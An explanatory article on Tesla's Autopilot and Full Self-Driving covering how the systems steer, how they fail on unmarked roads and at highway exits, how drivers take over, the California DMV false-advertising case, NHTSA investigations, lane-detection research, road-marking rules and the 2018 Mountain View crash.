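# Tesla Autopilot on unmarked roads and highway exits: how it fails, how drivers take over, and whether partial automation is safe

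## What does Autopilot do, and what must the driver do?

Autopilot is Tesla's driver-assistance system. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it at all times and take control whenever it fails. Tesla designed it for highways with clear lane lines, and it is least reliable where those lines are missing, worn or splitting. Its safety therefore depends heavily on whether drivers notice problems in time.

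A driver might join a well-marked highway, switch Autopilot on and set the speed to 110 km/h. For half an hour the car keeps to the middle of its lane and slows behind trucks, and the driver does little except hold the wheel and watch the road. The car then reaches a stretch of new asphalt where the road crew has not yet painted the lines. It may follow the path of the vehicle ahead, or it may sound a chime and stop steering. It may also wander out of its lane without warning, leaving the driver to notice the error. A few kilometres later the driver reaches the exit. Basic Autopilot does not follow a route, so the driver signals and turns the wheel toward the ramp, and the automated steering switches off.

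### What each part controls

Basic Autopilot has two parts, Traffic-Aware Cruise Control and Autosteer. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a set speed on an empty road and slows the car to keep a chosen distance from a vehicle in front, while the driver steers. Autosteer adds steering. *Autopilot Features*, a page of Tesla's owner's manual for the Model X, explains that Autosteer uses the car's cameras to detect lane markings, road edges and other vehicles, and that cruise control always runs when Autosteer does.

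According to the technology site TechSpot, Autopilot uses neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, to track the lane boundaries in the camera images. It then plans a path between those boundaries and continuously sends small commands to the electric power steering. Lane lines are therefore a main input to the steering. When the cameras cannot find any, Autosteer may infer the lane from the vehicle ahead. Tesla also limits how sharply Autosteer can turn the wheel, and warns that the car may not manage tight bends.

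Near exits, Autopilot adjusts only the car's speed. The car begins to slow when the driver is in the right-most lane (in countries that drive on the right) and signals toward a ramp within 50 meters of it. On the ramp, in some regions, cruise control may lower the set speed in steps of 5 km/h, to as little as 40 km/h, to match the speeds other Teslas have reported there. Tesla tells drivers not to rely on this adjustment, because there may not be enough data for a given ramp.

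To take an exit, the car needs a further feature, Navigate on Autopilot, which follows the navigation route along controlled-access highways, changing lanes and choosing the right branch at interchanges. For years Tesla sold it with automatic lane changes in a mid-priced package called Enhanced Autopilot. The next tier up, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also drives on city streets and responds to traffic lights and stop signs. The table shows what the car and the driver do when each system is working normally. The driver must supervise in every case.

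| Feature in use | Speed and following distance | Steering within the lane | Lane changes and exits along a route | City streets and traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-Aware Cruise Control | Car | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| Basic Autopilot (cruise control and Autosteer) | Car | Car | Driver | Driver |
| Navigate on Autopilot | Car | Car | Car, on highways | Driver |
| FSD (Supervised) | Car | Car | Car | Car |

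### Level 2 and Level 3

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Cruise control alone is Level 1 because it controls speed while the driver steers. Autopilot and FSD (Supervised) are both Level 2, or partial automation. The system controls steering and speed together, but the driver must supervise continuously and remains responsible.

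Within set conditions, a Level 3 system monitors the road as well as driving. The driver may attend to something else, but must resume driving when the system issues a takeover request, which is a visual, audible or tactile warning to take control. The system therefore has to detect that it is reaching its limits early enough to give the driver time to respond. A Level 2 system may also warn the driver, and Autopilot often does, but its design does not depend on the warning because the driver is supposed to have seen the problem already.

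FSD and basic Autopilot are both Level 2 systems, because the driver has to catch whatever the software misses. FSD can drive across a city and basic Autopilot cannot, but handling more kinds of road does not move a car from Level 2 to Level 3.

### Losing and regaining control

Engineers use a handful of terms for what happens when this arrangement comes under strain, and everyday speech tends to blur them.

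The *operational design domain* is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system's makers intend it to work. Autosteer's domain includes a divided highway with freshly painted lane lines on a clear day, but not a farm track with no lines, even if the car lets the driver switch Autosteer on there.

A *disengagement* occurs when the driver or the system switches off automated control. Pressing the brake disengages both halves of Autopilot, as does opening a door, releasing the seatbelt or going faster than 140 km/h. Autosteer also switches off when a driver ignores repeated reminders to hold the wheel. Tesla notes that the car then begins regenerative braking, in which the motor slows the car and recovers energy, as though the driver had lifted off the accelerator.

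An *override* is a steering, braking or accelerator input that replaces some or all of the automated control, whether or not the driver intends it. Pressing the accelerator to pass a truck overrides the set speed, but Autosteer keeps steering, and the car returns to its set speed when the driver lifts off. According to Tesla, even a slight turning force on the wheel can end Autosteer, but the company does not list steering among the actions that cancel cruise control. So a driver who nudges the wheel with a knee could have to steer a car that is still holding its speed.

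A *takeover* begins when the driver notices the need to resume control and ends when they are steering and braking adequately. Suppose the car stops detecting a faded lane line in a bend. A chime sounds, and the display shows a message that Autosteer is aborting and the driver must steer. The driver looks up from the speedometer, sees the car heading for the shoulder, tightens both hands on the wheel and steers away from it. In this example, Autosteer disengages in an instant, but the takeover lasts until the car is safely in its lane again.

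A *silent failure* is an error that the system does not detect, so it issues no takeover request. For example, the right-hand line of the driver's lane may bend toward the ramp at an exit. The car may follow that line for a moment and then head into the gore area, the triangle of pavement between the through lane and the exit lane. The steering icon stays blue, as it does whenever Autosteer is active, so the driver can notice the error only by watching the road.

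### From Autosteer's release to the California ruling

Tesla has used the name Autopilot since 2014 and Full Self-Driving Capability since 2016, according to a company legal filing quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). Autosteer reached customers in October 2015 through a wireless software update to cars already on the road. Navigate on Autopilot followed in 2018. From 2019 Tesla included basic Autopilot on every new car at no extra charge, and in 2020 it began letting selected customers try automated driving on city streets.

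The names drew objections almost from the start, because an aircraft's autopilot and a "fully self-driving" car both suggest a machine that needs little watching. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, acted on the objection. The DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) begins its chronology in May 2021, when Tesla's website described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat." No Tesla with those features could drive that way. The DMV filed formal accusations in November 2023, and Tesla afterwards replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)."

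An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and found against Tesla that November. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading 'Autopilot' marketing* quotes the judge as writing that the name Autopilot belongs to "a long but unlawful tradition" of being vague on purpose to mislead buyers. The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to manufacture and to sell cars in California for 30 days each. On December 16, 2025, the DMV adopted the findings but softened the penalty. It put the manufacturing suspension on permanent hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin.

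On February 17, 2026, the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had complied by dropping the name from its California marketing and would keep both licenses.

That same month, Tesla asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to vacate the order, saying it "wrongfully and baselessly" labeled the company a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). Tesla mainly argues that the DMV produced no evidence that any California customer was actually confused, and that nobody can buy or use the features without seeing repeated warnings that they need supervision (heise, *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*). Whatever its legal merit, the argument about evidence has some force as a point about drivers, because a ruling that a name is misleading does not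 measure how many people it misled, let alone how many watched the road less closely as a result.

Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that a federal appeals court withdrew class-action status from a separate consumer lawsuit over "Full Self-Driving" in October 2026. The court did so because there was no proof that all the class members had seen the same statement on Tesla's website about the cars' hardware. The ruling was about whether they could sue together, and it did not find that the statement was true.

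### Which cars still have it

Tesla went further than California required by removing Autosteer from new cars. The ruling concerned a name, and InsideEVs' *Now We Know Why Tesla Killed Autopilot* argues that the company could have kept the feature and sold it under another one. Tesla started with the Cybertruck pickup and, in October 2025, the cheaper "Standard" versions of its other models. Electrek's *Tesla cuts standard Autopilot, paywalls basic safety feature behind FSD subscription* (2026) reports that Tesla extended the change to all new Model 3 and Model Y orders in North America in January 2026. Those cars now come with cruise control only, and a buyer who wants the car to steer has to subscribe to FSD, at $99 a month in the United States.

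Money is a more likely motive than the ruling. One milestone in the pay package of Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, is 10 million active FSD subscriptions. Tesla reported 1.74 million for the third quarter of 2026. *Tesla FSD 'subscriptions' hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk's pay package wants* (Lambert, 2026) points out that this figure includes people who bought the software outright.

The change applies to new cars. Existing owners keep the features that came with their original purchase, according to Carscoops, so American and Canadian drivers still use Autosteer every day under a name that Tesla no longer uses to sell it in California. Even owners who transferred a paid package to a new Tesla kept basic Autopilot on the old car, according to Tesla's *Enhanced Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Transfers*. The transfer offer ended in March 2026.

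Elsewhere, the features Tesla offers vary by country and have kept changing. The Netherlands approved FSD in April 2026, the first European country to do so, and by May Tesla had dropped basic Autopilot from new Dutch orders. Tesla's order pages for Germany and France still included it free at that point, according to Electrek's *Tesla moves Basic Autopilot features to paid FSD where available* (2026). Later that month, Tesla stopped selling Enhanced Autopilot, the cheaper way to buy highway navigation, across Europe, according to McDee's *Tesla switches to subscription-only Full Self-Driving in Europe* (2026). In China, basic Autopilot was still standard in January 2026, according to the Internet Info Agency (2026).

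Germany's transport ministry also objected that the name "Full Self-Driving" misdescribes a system whose driver must pay attention at all times. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that by October 2026 Tesla was selling the system in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving." The American name stayed the same. Schmidt (2026) reported in *Tesla FSD* that in November the Dutch vehicle authority cleared the way for a release in nine partner countries.

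On its October earnings call, Tesla also promised to let customers use FSD without supervision in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). As of December 2026, the FSD it sells to customers is still a Level 2 system.

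## What happens when the lane lines disappear?

Autosteer may keep steering when the lane lines disappear. It may cope, hand control to the driver or fail without warning, depending largely on what the cameras can find in place of the missing line.

### From camera image to steering wheel

Tesla does not publish the inner workings of Autosteer, but lane-keeping systems of this type follow the same basic steps. A camera photographs the road many times a second. A neural network searches each image for the long, thin shapes of lane lines, or for the edge where asphalt meets grass or gravel. The software converts those shapes into distances on the road and takes the midpoint between the left and right boundaries as the centre of the lane. It then plans a smooth path to that midpoint and calculates the wheel angle needed to follow it.

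Suppose the left line is 1.7 m from the middle of the car and the right line is 1.9 m away. The lane centre is then 0.1 m to the right, so the car steers gently right. Now suppose the right line has worn away and the network detects a pavement seam 2.7 m to the right instead. The calculated centre jumps to 0.5 m right, and the car steers towards it. Taking more pictures does not help if they all show the same seam. The steering loop cannot correct the error because it only keeps the car close to the planned path.

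Lane lines are hard to detect even on a decent road. *Structure-Enhanced Features and Quality-Aware Dynamic Anchor Scoring for Robust Lane Detection* (Cai, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes lane markings as thin, sparse and often interrupted by worn paint, glare, shadows or traffic, so a detector has to infer a whole line from fragments. Many detectors propose a large number of candidate lines, score each one, and keep the highest-scoring one from each group of near-duplicates. But a candidate can score highly when it is in the wrong place, or when there is no line there at all, and the detector may then discard a better-placed one.

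Cai and colleagues retrained an existing lane detector so that each candidate line's score reflected how closely it overlapped the true line, with a penalty for false candidates that scored highly. They also added a module that helps join broken line fragments. On VIL-100, a set of difficult driving scenes from video, the changes together cut false lines from 4.43% to 4.26% and missed lines from 4.90% to 4.69%. These gains are small, given that the changes targeted the problem directly. A system that hands control back to the driver only when such a score drops too low will sometimes keep steering along a false line.

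### What can stand in for a missing line

When one lane line disappears, the simplest substitute is the line on the other side of the lane. If the software detects only the right-hand line, it can assume a normal lane width and steer a fixed distance from that line. This puts the car off-centre when the lane is wider or narrower than normal. Suppose the software assumes 3.6 m and keeps the middle of the car 1.8 m from the right-hand line, but roadworks have narrowed the lane to 3.0 m. The car now runs 0.3 m too far left. If it is 1.9 m wide, it has 0.25 m to spare on that side, instead of the 0.55 m it would have if centred.

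The edge of the road is another possible guide, and on a country lane it may be the only one. But the edge bends away at every driveway, lay-by and junction. A two-way road with no centre line poses a worse problem, because centring the car between the two edges would put it in the middle of the road, where oncoming cars also drive. The software has to recognise that the road carries traffic in both directions and keep the car in its own half.

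Following the vehicle ahead doesn't require seeing the road surface, but it goes wrong as soon as that vehicle changes lanes, drifts or leaves the highway. The vehicle ahead can also block the cameras' view. Tesla's *Limitations and Warnings*, a page of the Model 3 owner's manual, lists driving very close behind another vehicle among the conditions in which Autosteer is unlikely to work properly for this reason.

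A map can supply the number of lanes and the shape of the next bend, but it may be out of date, particularly after roadworks. The car must also locate itself on the map, and an ordinary satellite fix can be wrong by several metres, more than the width of a lane. Tesla acknowledges that, because of the limits of satellite positioning, its cruise control may slow the car near an exit that the driver does not intend to take.

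The last substitute for lane lines is what the network has learned from other roads. After training on a great many of them, it can predict where the lanes probably run from kerbs, parked cars, tyre tracks and the general shape of the scene, much as human drivers do on an unpainted street. The prediction is less reliable when the road is less like those in the training data, and an odd junction or a temporary diversion may resemble none of them.

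### When Autosteer copes and when it does not

By 2018, Autosteer could sometimes work without lane markings. Teslarati's *Watch Tesla's latest Autopilot handle roads with no lane markings* describes a video from that year in which an owner drove from a marked two-lane road onto an unmarked stretch at 50 to 60 mph (80 to 97 km/h). The road had bends and several turnoffs, and another vehicle came the other way. Autopilot stayed on throughout, and the car did not slow down or wander. Tesla had just rewritten much of the software, and viewers were delighted.

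One successful drive proves that the car could do it but doesn't give a success rate, and owners can choose which drives they upload. In a 2020 video, InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Update Tested On Tricky Roads For The First Time*, the driver took a Tesla onto roads he had never driven before, and Autopilot handled several of them better than the reviewer expected. Then, on a two-lane curve with oncoming traffic close by, the car failed to slow enough and almost crossed the line before the driver grabbed the wheel. Tesla has replaced the software many times since both videos were made.

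A handover at least alerts the driver, which makes it better than a silent failure, but it carries some risk of its own. In *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2025) simulated highway roadworks where automated cars gave control back to their drivers. As the share of automated cars rose, single-vehicle conflicts, or near misses, became rarer, but conflicts between vehicles became more likely. These results come from a traffic model rather than records of real crashes, and the model assumed that drivers recovered their skill at a fixed rate after taking over.

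The worst case is a silent failure, as when a Tesla on Autopilot steered into a highway barrier at Mountain View, California, in 2018. Tesla names many conditions that could lead to one. Autosteer is "particularly unlikely to operate as intended" when it cannot accurately determine the lane markings, and the company gives these examples:

- The markings are excessively worn.
- Old markings are still visible.
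- Road crews have moved the markings during construction.
- The markings change quickly because lanes branch off, cross over or merge.
- Objects or landscape features cast strong shadows on the markings.
- The surface has seams or other high-contrast lines.

Only the first of these involves missing paint. The rest involve lines that are ambiguous or aren't lane lines at all. This fits how detectors work. On a blank road, the software may detect that it has too little evidence of a lane, but an old white line that a road crew failed to scrape off looks like strong evidence.

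Tesla's list also includes rain, snow, fog, low sun, hills, sharp curves, rough surfaces and toll booths. The company tells drivers not to use Autosteer in construction zones, and never to depend on it "to determine an appropriate driving path." In practice, the driver has to judge the path continuously while the car steers.

### How quickly a small error matters

A car that is 1.9 m wide and centred in a 3.6 m lane has 0.85 m of room on each side. At 30 m/s, or 108 km/h, suppose it points 2 degrees away from the direction of the lane. Its sideways speed is its forward speed multiplied by the sine of that angle:

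30 × sin 2° ≈ 1.05 m/s

At an angle of only two degrees, the car drifts sideways at 1.05 m/s, so its side covers the 0.85 m to the line in about 0.8 seconds, while the car travels roughly 24 m down the road. A driver glancing at the dashboard could easily miss the whole event. Any warning has to come early enough to leave the driver part of that time to react.

Halving the error to 1 degree doubles the time to 1.6 seconds, and so does halving the speed. An error of half a degree at full speed leaves a little over 3 seconds. An attentive driver therefore has a decent chance to take over if the car drifts slowly, but may not if it locks onto a diverging line.

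Bends produce the same result without any initial error in direction. If the software loses the lane and holds the wheel straight where the road begins to curve, the car's distance from the lane centre is approximately *s*²/2*R*, where *s* is the distance travelled and *R* is the radius of the bend. On a gentle curve with a radius of 1,000 m, the car uses up its 0.85 m after 41 m, or 1.4 seconds. At a radius of 500 m, this takes about one second.

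These figures assume that nobody corrects the error and that the car started in the middle of the lane. A car that reaches the line won't necessarily crash, since there may be an empty shoulder beyond it, but on an undivided road there may be an oncoming truck.

### How researchers test detectors without visible lines

Researchers test lane detectors on large collections of road photographs in which people have marked the lanes. One of the most widely used, CULane, has about 34,700 test images in categories that include ordinary roads, night, glare, curves and "no line." Where no paint is visible, annotators mark where the lane boundaries should be, so the detector's output can still be scored.

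*HG-Lane* (2026), which uses the CULane rules, explains the scoring. The researchers widen the detected line and the marked line by 30 pixels, then divide the area the two share by the total area they cover. A result above 0.5 usually counts as a correct detection. The overall score is called F1, and *LanePerf* (2025) describes it as the most common measure in the field. It combines precision (*P*), the share of detected lines that are correct, with recall (*R*), the share of real lines that the detector found:

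F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If a set of images contains 100 real lines and the detector draws 100 lines, of which 56 match, its F1 score is 56%.

That is close to the best result on roads without visible lines in *DiffusionLane* (2025), which introduced a new detector and compared it with more than a dozen others. The table shows the best version of that detector alongside two older systems, SCNN (2018) and CLRNet (2022).

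| Detector | Ordinary roads | Curves | Night | No visible lines | All conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 90.60 | 64.40 | 66.10 | 43.40 | 71.60 |
| CLRNet | 93.49 | 72.77 | 75.02 | 54.01 | 79.73 |
| DiffusionLane | 94.15 | 75.02 | 76.87 | 56.45 | 81.32 |

The gap in scores between ordinary roads and roads without visible lines was 47 points in 2018 and is still 38 points for the newest of the three. Most of the improvement came before 2022. DiffusionLane's overall score of 81.32 was a record when it appeared, and work in 2026 has produced more small gains on other detectors. Cai and colleagues, for example, raised one detector's overall score from 78.95 to 79.09.

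An overlap of 0.5 is also fairly generous. When Cai and colleagues required 0.75, the improved detector's score fell from 79.09 to 60.86. Many of the lines counted as correct at 0.5 were therefore only roughly in the right place, which matters when the car has 0.85 m to spare.

CULane also includes crossroads with no lanes to detect, where any line drawn is a mistake. The best version of *DiffusionLane* drew 1,133. The detector also made more errors on unfamiliar images. On TuSimple, a collection of highway photographs, 2.15% of the lines one version drew were false. On TuLane, a test for which the researchers had trained it only on images from a different source, 26.11% were false. Other detectors did worse on TuLane, so this is a general weakness of learned road layouts.

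Bad weather is harder to test because somebody has to photograph it and then mark lanes that are barely visible. *HG-Lane* avoids this by generating snow, rain, fog, night and dusk scenes from ordinary CULane photographs, 5,000 of each. The clear originals show where the lines are. Artificial snow may not fool a detector in the same way as real snow, however.

These scores show that inferring an invisible line is much harder than finding a painted one, and that years of research have only partly closed the gap. They do not measure Autopilot. The detectors in the table work from single photographs, while a Tesla has several cameras and a continuous view of the road, and may have a vehicle ahead to follow. A score of 56 also does not mean that a car would leave its lane 44% of the time.

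### Networks that learn to drive from video

To handle roads without lane lines, Tesla stopped relying on a separate lane-finding step in FSD. In version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, the company replaced most of its hand-written code for city driving with a single neural network trained on millions of video clips of people driving. Engineers call this an end-to-end network because it turns camera images directly into driving commands. Tesla made the same change for highway driving later that year.

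The older approach has to locate the lane lines before it can plan anything. An end-to-end network can learn to keep right and leave room for parked cars without ever drawing a lane boundary, if its training clips include plenty of people driving down unpainted residential streets. This should make missing paint less of a special case, and there is a hint in the manual that it has. Tesla gives ten examples of situations in which an FSD driver may need to intervene, including construction zones, debris and sharply curving roads, and none of them involves worn or missing lines. However, a general note at the top of the same page still warns that faded markings can affect Autopilot features.

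The drawback is that an end-to-end network's mistakes are harder to predict and explain. When a lane detector picks the wrong line, an engineer can look at that line, but an end-to-end network may contain no equivalent. It may also have no single lane score that could trigger a takeover request by falling below a threshold, although Tesla can build other checks around the network. A driver can prepare for a stretch of missing paint but not for a sudden swerve, which Tesla warns can happen on FSD "even when driving conditions appear normal and straight-forward."

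Teslas also don't all run the same network. Cars with the older Hardware 3 computer stayed on version 12.6 for more than a year while newer cars moved to versions 13 and 14, according to Teslarati. On its first-quarter 2026 earnings call, Tesla promised a reduced version 14 for the older cars that June. If one Tesla handles an unmarked road well, that is therefore weak evidence that another will, and even weaker evidence that basic Autosteer will, whose warnings are still mainly about lane markings.

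### Lane errors where the lines were visible

A US investigation suggests that FSD can also go wrong when the road markings are clear. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, opened the investigation on October 7, 2025, covering an estimated 2.88 million vehicles. The opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), describes red-light violations and two kinds of lane error.

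In one kind, cars on FSD allegedly entered opposing lanes during or after a turn, crossed double yellow lines while going straight, or tried to turn onto a road in the wrong direction despite warning signs. NHTSA had 18 complaints of this, plus two media reports and two of the crash reports that carmakers must file when driver-assistance systems are involved. In the other kind, cars allegedly went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane meant for through traffic. NHTSA had six complaints, one media report and four crash reports of this. Some complaints described more than one error, so the counts can't be added to get a total.

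Complainants also alleged that FSD gave no warning of what it was about to do. NHTSA noted that in some incidents the car seemed to change into an opposing lane "with little notice to a driver or opportunity to intervene." If that is right, even an attentive driver may not have had time to take over, as a Level 2 system requires.

These are mostly allegations, and there are few of them for such a large fleet. Nobody can calculate an error rate from them without knowing how far people drove on FSD. NHTSA requested that mileage in December 2025, when it had 62 complaints and 14 crash reports covering all the alleged violations. In the same letter, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency told Tesla to reconstruct each alleged crash from 30 seconds before the first violation. It asked which lane markings the system had detected, whether it had detected them correctly, whether they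 conflicted with the map, and where the car had planned to go.

Those details would show whether a car crossed a double yellow line because its software failed to detect the line or because the software detected it and planned a path across it anyway. Fresh paint could help only with the first fault. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, the agency and Tesla had held a series of meetings about the investigation.

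A separate NHTSA investigation, opened in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, bears more directly on handovers. It examines whether FSD can detect that its view of the road has deteriorated and respond appropriately. A system that cannot recognise glare or fog cannot warn the driver about it. Insurance Journal reported that in March 2026 the agency expanded the inquiry to about 3.2 million vehicles and moved it to a more advanced stage, which typically precedes a potential recall.

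### Would better road markings help?

Highway agencies can also help by painting lines that cameras detect more easily. In the United States, the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) sets the national rules for road markings in the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices for Streets and Highways* (MUTCD). The current version, the 11th edition with Revision 1, took effect on March 5, 2026.

The manual allows a normal line to be 4 to 6 inches wide (10 to 15 cm). FHWA's *Part 3 Markings* (2023) notes that the wider line can benefit both human drivers and automated systems. For a camera that spreads 1,280 pixels across a 50-degree view, a 4-inch line 50 m away is about three pixels wide, and a 6-inch line is more than four. At that distance, a little wear or glare can erase much of the narrower line.

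FHWA recommends painting broken lines as 10-foot dashes with 30-foot gaps, so three quarters of a broken line is bare road. Many roads need no lines at all. Freeways must have lane lines and edge lines. Rural main roads must have edge lines, and two-lane urban main roads must have centre lines, only if they are at least 20 feet wide and carry at least 6,000 vehicles a day. FHWA's manual recommends lines on some quieter roads, but an unmarked country lane may still comply with it.

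At exits, the manual requires a dotted white line between a through lane and the deceleration lane beside it. Where the ramp instead leaves the highway at an angle, a dotted line must continue the edge line across the opening, which gives a lane-keeping system something to follow past the exit. Solid white lines must run along both sides of the gore area. Chevrons inside it, which make it look less like a lane, are optional.

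FHWA gives non-binding advice on automated vehicles in the MUTCD's *Part 5. Traffic Control Device Considerations for Automated Vehicles*. It suggests that agencies that want to accommodate these vehicles consider 6-inch lines, chevrons at exits, dashes of uniform length, and dark contrast markings on pale concrete. FHWA also warns that the remains of old markings in work zones can lead automated systems to position a car wrongly, a problem also on Tesla's own list.

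The advice briefly made the rules for exits unclear, because it listed dotted lines at ramps as something to "consider" when Part 3 already required them at exits. *Dotted Edge Line Consistency Between Parts 3 and 5*, a January 2026 recommendation from the national advisory committee NCUTCD, proposed deleting the item for that reason. Revision 1 kept the item but limited it to entrance ramps, according to FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition, Revision 1 Supplemental Summary of Changes*. Dotted lines are still required at exits.

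Paint also has to stay visible. On roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more, FHWA requires agencies to have a method for keeping lines above a minimum level of retroreflectivity, which is how well they reflect headlight beams back toward the driver. The minimum is 50 millicandelas per square metre per lux, and FHWA recommends 100 where the speed limit is 70 mph or more. Agencies may exempt roads that carry fewer than 6,000 vehicles a day, as well as dotted extension lines through interchanges. The minimum does not apply to chevrons. An exit can therefore have all the required markings and still have markings that are hard to see at night.

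## Why are highway exits hard for automated steering?

Highway exits are hard for automated steering even when the lane markings are clear, because one edge of the lane splits into two branches and the software has to select which one to follow. It can follow the wrong branch, steer between the two, or start to leave the highway too late. Even if it follows the right branch, the car may enter the ramp too fast.

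### How the lane seems to change shape

Before an exit on the right, a car in the right-hand lane may travel for many kilometres between two lines 3.6 m apart. At the exit, the right-hand line bends away along the ramp, and the line the car should follow resumes further on, at the tip of the gore area. A dotted line should bridge the opening, but if it is worn or the detector misses it, the only right-hand line in view for a moment is the one that leads off the highway.

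Suppose the ramp leaves at an angle of 3 degrees and the software mistakes the ramp's outer line for the edge of the lane. After 32 m, that line is about 1.7 m beyond the true edge, so the lane seems to be 5.3 m wide and its calculated centre has moved 0.85 m to the right. A car 1.9 m wide, centred in the true lane, has only that much room on its right side. At 108 km/h, the shift takes just over a second, although real steering lags a little behind the calculation.

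The gore area's two solid white borders spread apart from its tip. At an angle of 3 degrees, they are 3.6 m apart about 69 m past the tip, and around there the gore has the width, surface and painted edges of a traffic lane. It ends at a barrier or a patch of grass. A human driver can usually tell from the signs and the barrier that nobody is supposed to drive there, but software that mainly looks for a pair of long lines may not. For that reason, *Provisions for Traffic Control Devices* (2026), from California's transport department, Caltrans, repeats the federal advice to consider painting chevrons in the gore.

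The software can fall back on a map or on the left-hand line, which continues as normal at a right-hand exit. It can also reject a lane that widens by 50% within one second. But following the left-hand line can fail where the exit is on the left, and the width check can reject a real lane, because some lanes widen before they split in two.

### Following the wrong branch

Owners described this error as soon as Autosteer came out. In *Tesla’s Coolest New Feature Has a Huge Problem*, Snyder (2015) relayed a forum post about a Tesla that steered for every exit when it was in the right lane at about 65 mph (105 km/h), even though the lane continued along the highway. Another owner had seen the same thing a few times and expected better maps to fix it. The forum post was about a colleague's car, so it is weak evidence, but a car that kept a fixed distance from the right-hand line would behave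 this way.

Researchers have since recorded the error on other roads. For *OpenLKA*, Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues (2025) rented cars in Tampa in the summer of 2024 and drove them with a windshield camera and a device that logged the car's internal messages. The full dataset covers 15 models and more than 130 hours of driving. In ordinary conditions, the cars stayed within about 0.15 m of the lane centre. At one fork, where the right-hand line split between the main road and a side road, the detection probability for that line fell below 0.2 and the car veered right. Wang and colleagues judged that without the driver's intervention, it would probably have taken an off-ramp, and they found similar cases throughout the data.

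A probability that low could at least trigger a warning, though by then the car may already be turning.

### Steering between the branches

At another spot in Tampa, where lines from two roads met, the camera picked up the wrong line and the measured width of the lane suddenly jumped. The car moved to the middle of this wider "lane," which put it on course between the two roads. The failure was silent because the detection probabilities for both lines stayed steady. Other cars handled such places well, so the error is avoidable. The rented fleet included Hondas, Toyotas, Fords, Kias and Hyundais as well as Teslas, and the problem affects automated lane-centring in general.

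The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, had reached a similar view some years earlier. Its test drives of a Model S suggested that lane markings and road seams at highway splits could mislead Autopilot, according to IIHS's *Fatal Tesla crash highlights risk of partial automation* (2018). Its engineers had seen similar problems in other makers' Level 2 systems. David Aylor, who managed the tests, pointed out that road splits can be tricky for human drivers too.

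A 2019 police report from New Jersey, quoted in Willems's *Destination Ditch*, describes the error at the Adams Lane exit on Route 1 in North Brunswick. The Tesla could have gone straight or exited but "instead split the difference." It left the road and knocked down several signs. The driver told police that he had tried to regain control and the car would not let him. Tesla replied that a driver can override Autopilot with a light touch on the wheel or brakes, and that it knew of no case in which the system had failed to disengage.

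Willems suspected that the driver had not been paying attention. The police believed the driver and brought no charges. The published account is good evidence of where the Tesla went, but poor evidence of why, because it contains no data from the car.

### The Mountain View crash

The evidence is much better for a fatal crash on March 23, 2018, because investigators recovered the car's own records. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents but cannot regulate carmakers. According to its report, *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, Walter Huang, 38, was driving a 2017 Model X to work on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot on.

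The far-left lane of the six southbound lanes was a carpool lane that exited to State Route 85. Huang was in the next lane, a carpool lane that continued along US-101. The gore area was therefore ahead on his left, and its right border was also the left edge of his lane. That line was in poor condition. In a presentation on its investigations, NTSB (2022) gave the sensors' failure to recognise it as one of the causes of difficulty.

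Huang had used Autopilot continuously for almost 19 minutes and had set the cruise control to 75 mph (121 km/h) on a 65 mph road. This table shows the last eight seconds, using figures from the NTSB presentation.

| Time before impact | Speed | Distance to impact | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 s | 64.3 mph (103 km/h) | 748 ft (228 m) | The car was following another vehicle, 84 ft (26 m) ahead |
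| 5.9 s | 64.1 mph (103 km/h) | 560 ft (171 m) | Autosteer steered left, toward the gore, and detected no hands on the wheel |
| 3.9 s | 61.9 mph (100 km/h) | 375 ft (114 m) | Cruise control no longer detected a vehicle ahead and began to accelerate |
| 0 s | 70.8 mph (114 km/h) | 0 | The car struck the end of a concrete barrier |

According to *Tesla crash*, from the engineering news site GlobalSpec, the car lost the lane lines and began to follow lines further to the left. About 3.5 seconds before impact, it again had a high-confidence line on its right. By then it was close to the middle of the gore and was tracking both of the gore's borders, each 8 inches (20 cm) wide. The line that should have been on the car's left was now on its right. Autosteer was centring the car between these two clear lines as if they marked a lane.

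The change of position also explains the acceleration. Once the Tesla had left its lane and entered the gore, the vehicle it had been following was no longer in front of it, so cruise control sped up toward the 75 mph setting, as it would on open road. Going from 61.9 to 70.8 mph raised the car's kinetic energy at impact by about 31%.

CollisionWeek's *NTSB Says Tesla Crash Investigation Demonstrates Limitations of Today's ADAS Systems* (2020) reports that the forward collision warning gave no alert and automatic emergency braking did not activate. Tesla still warns owners of a similar weakness in cruise control. Above 50 mph, it may not brake for a stationary object when the vehicle ahead moves out of the way.

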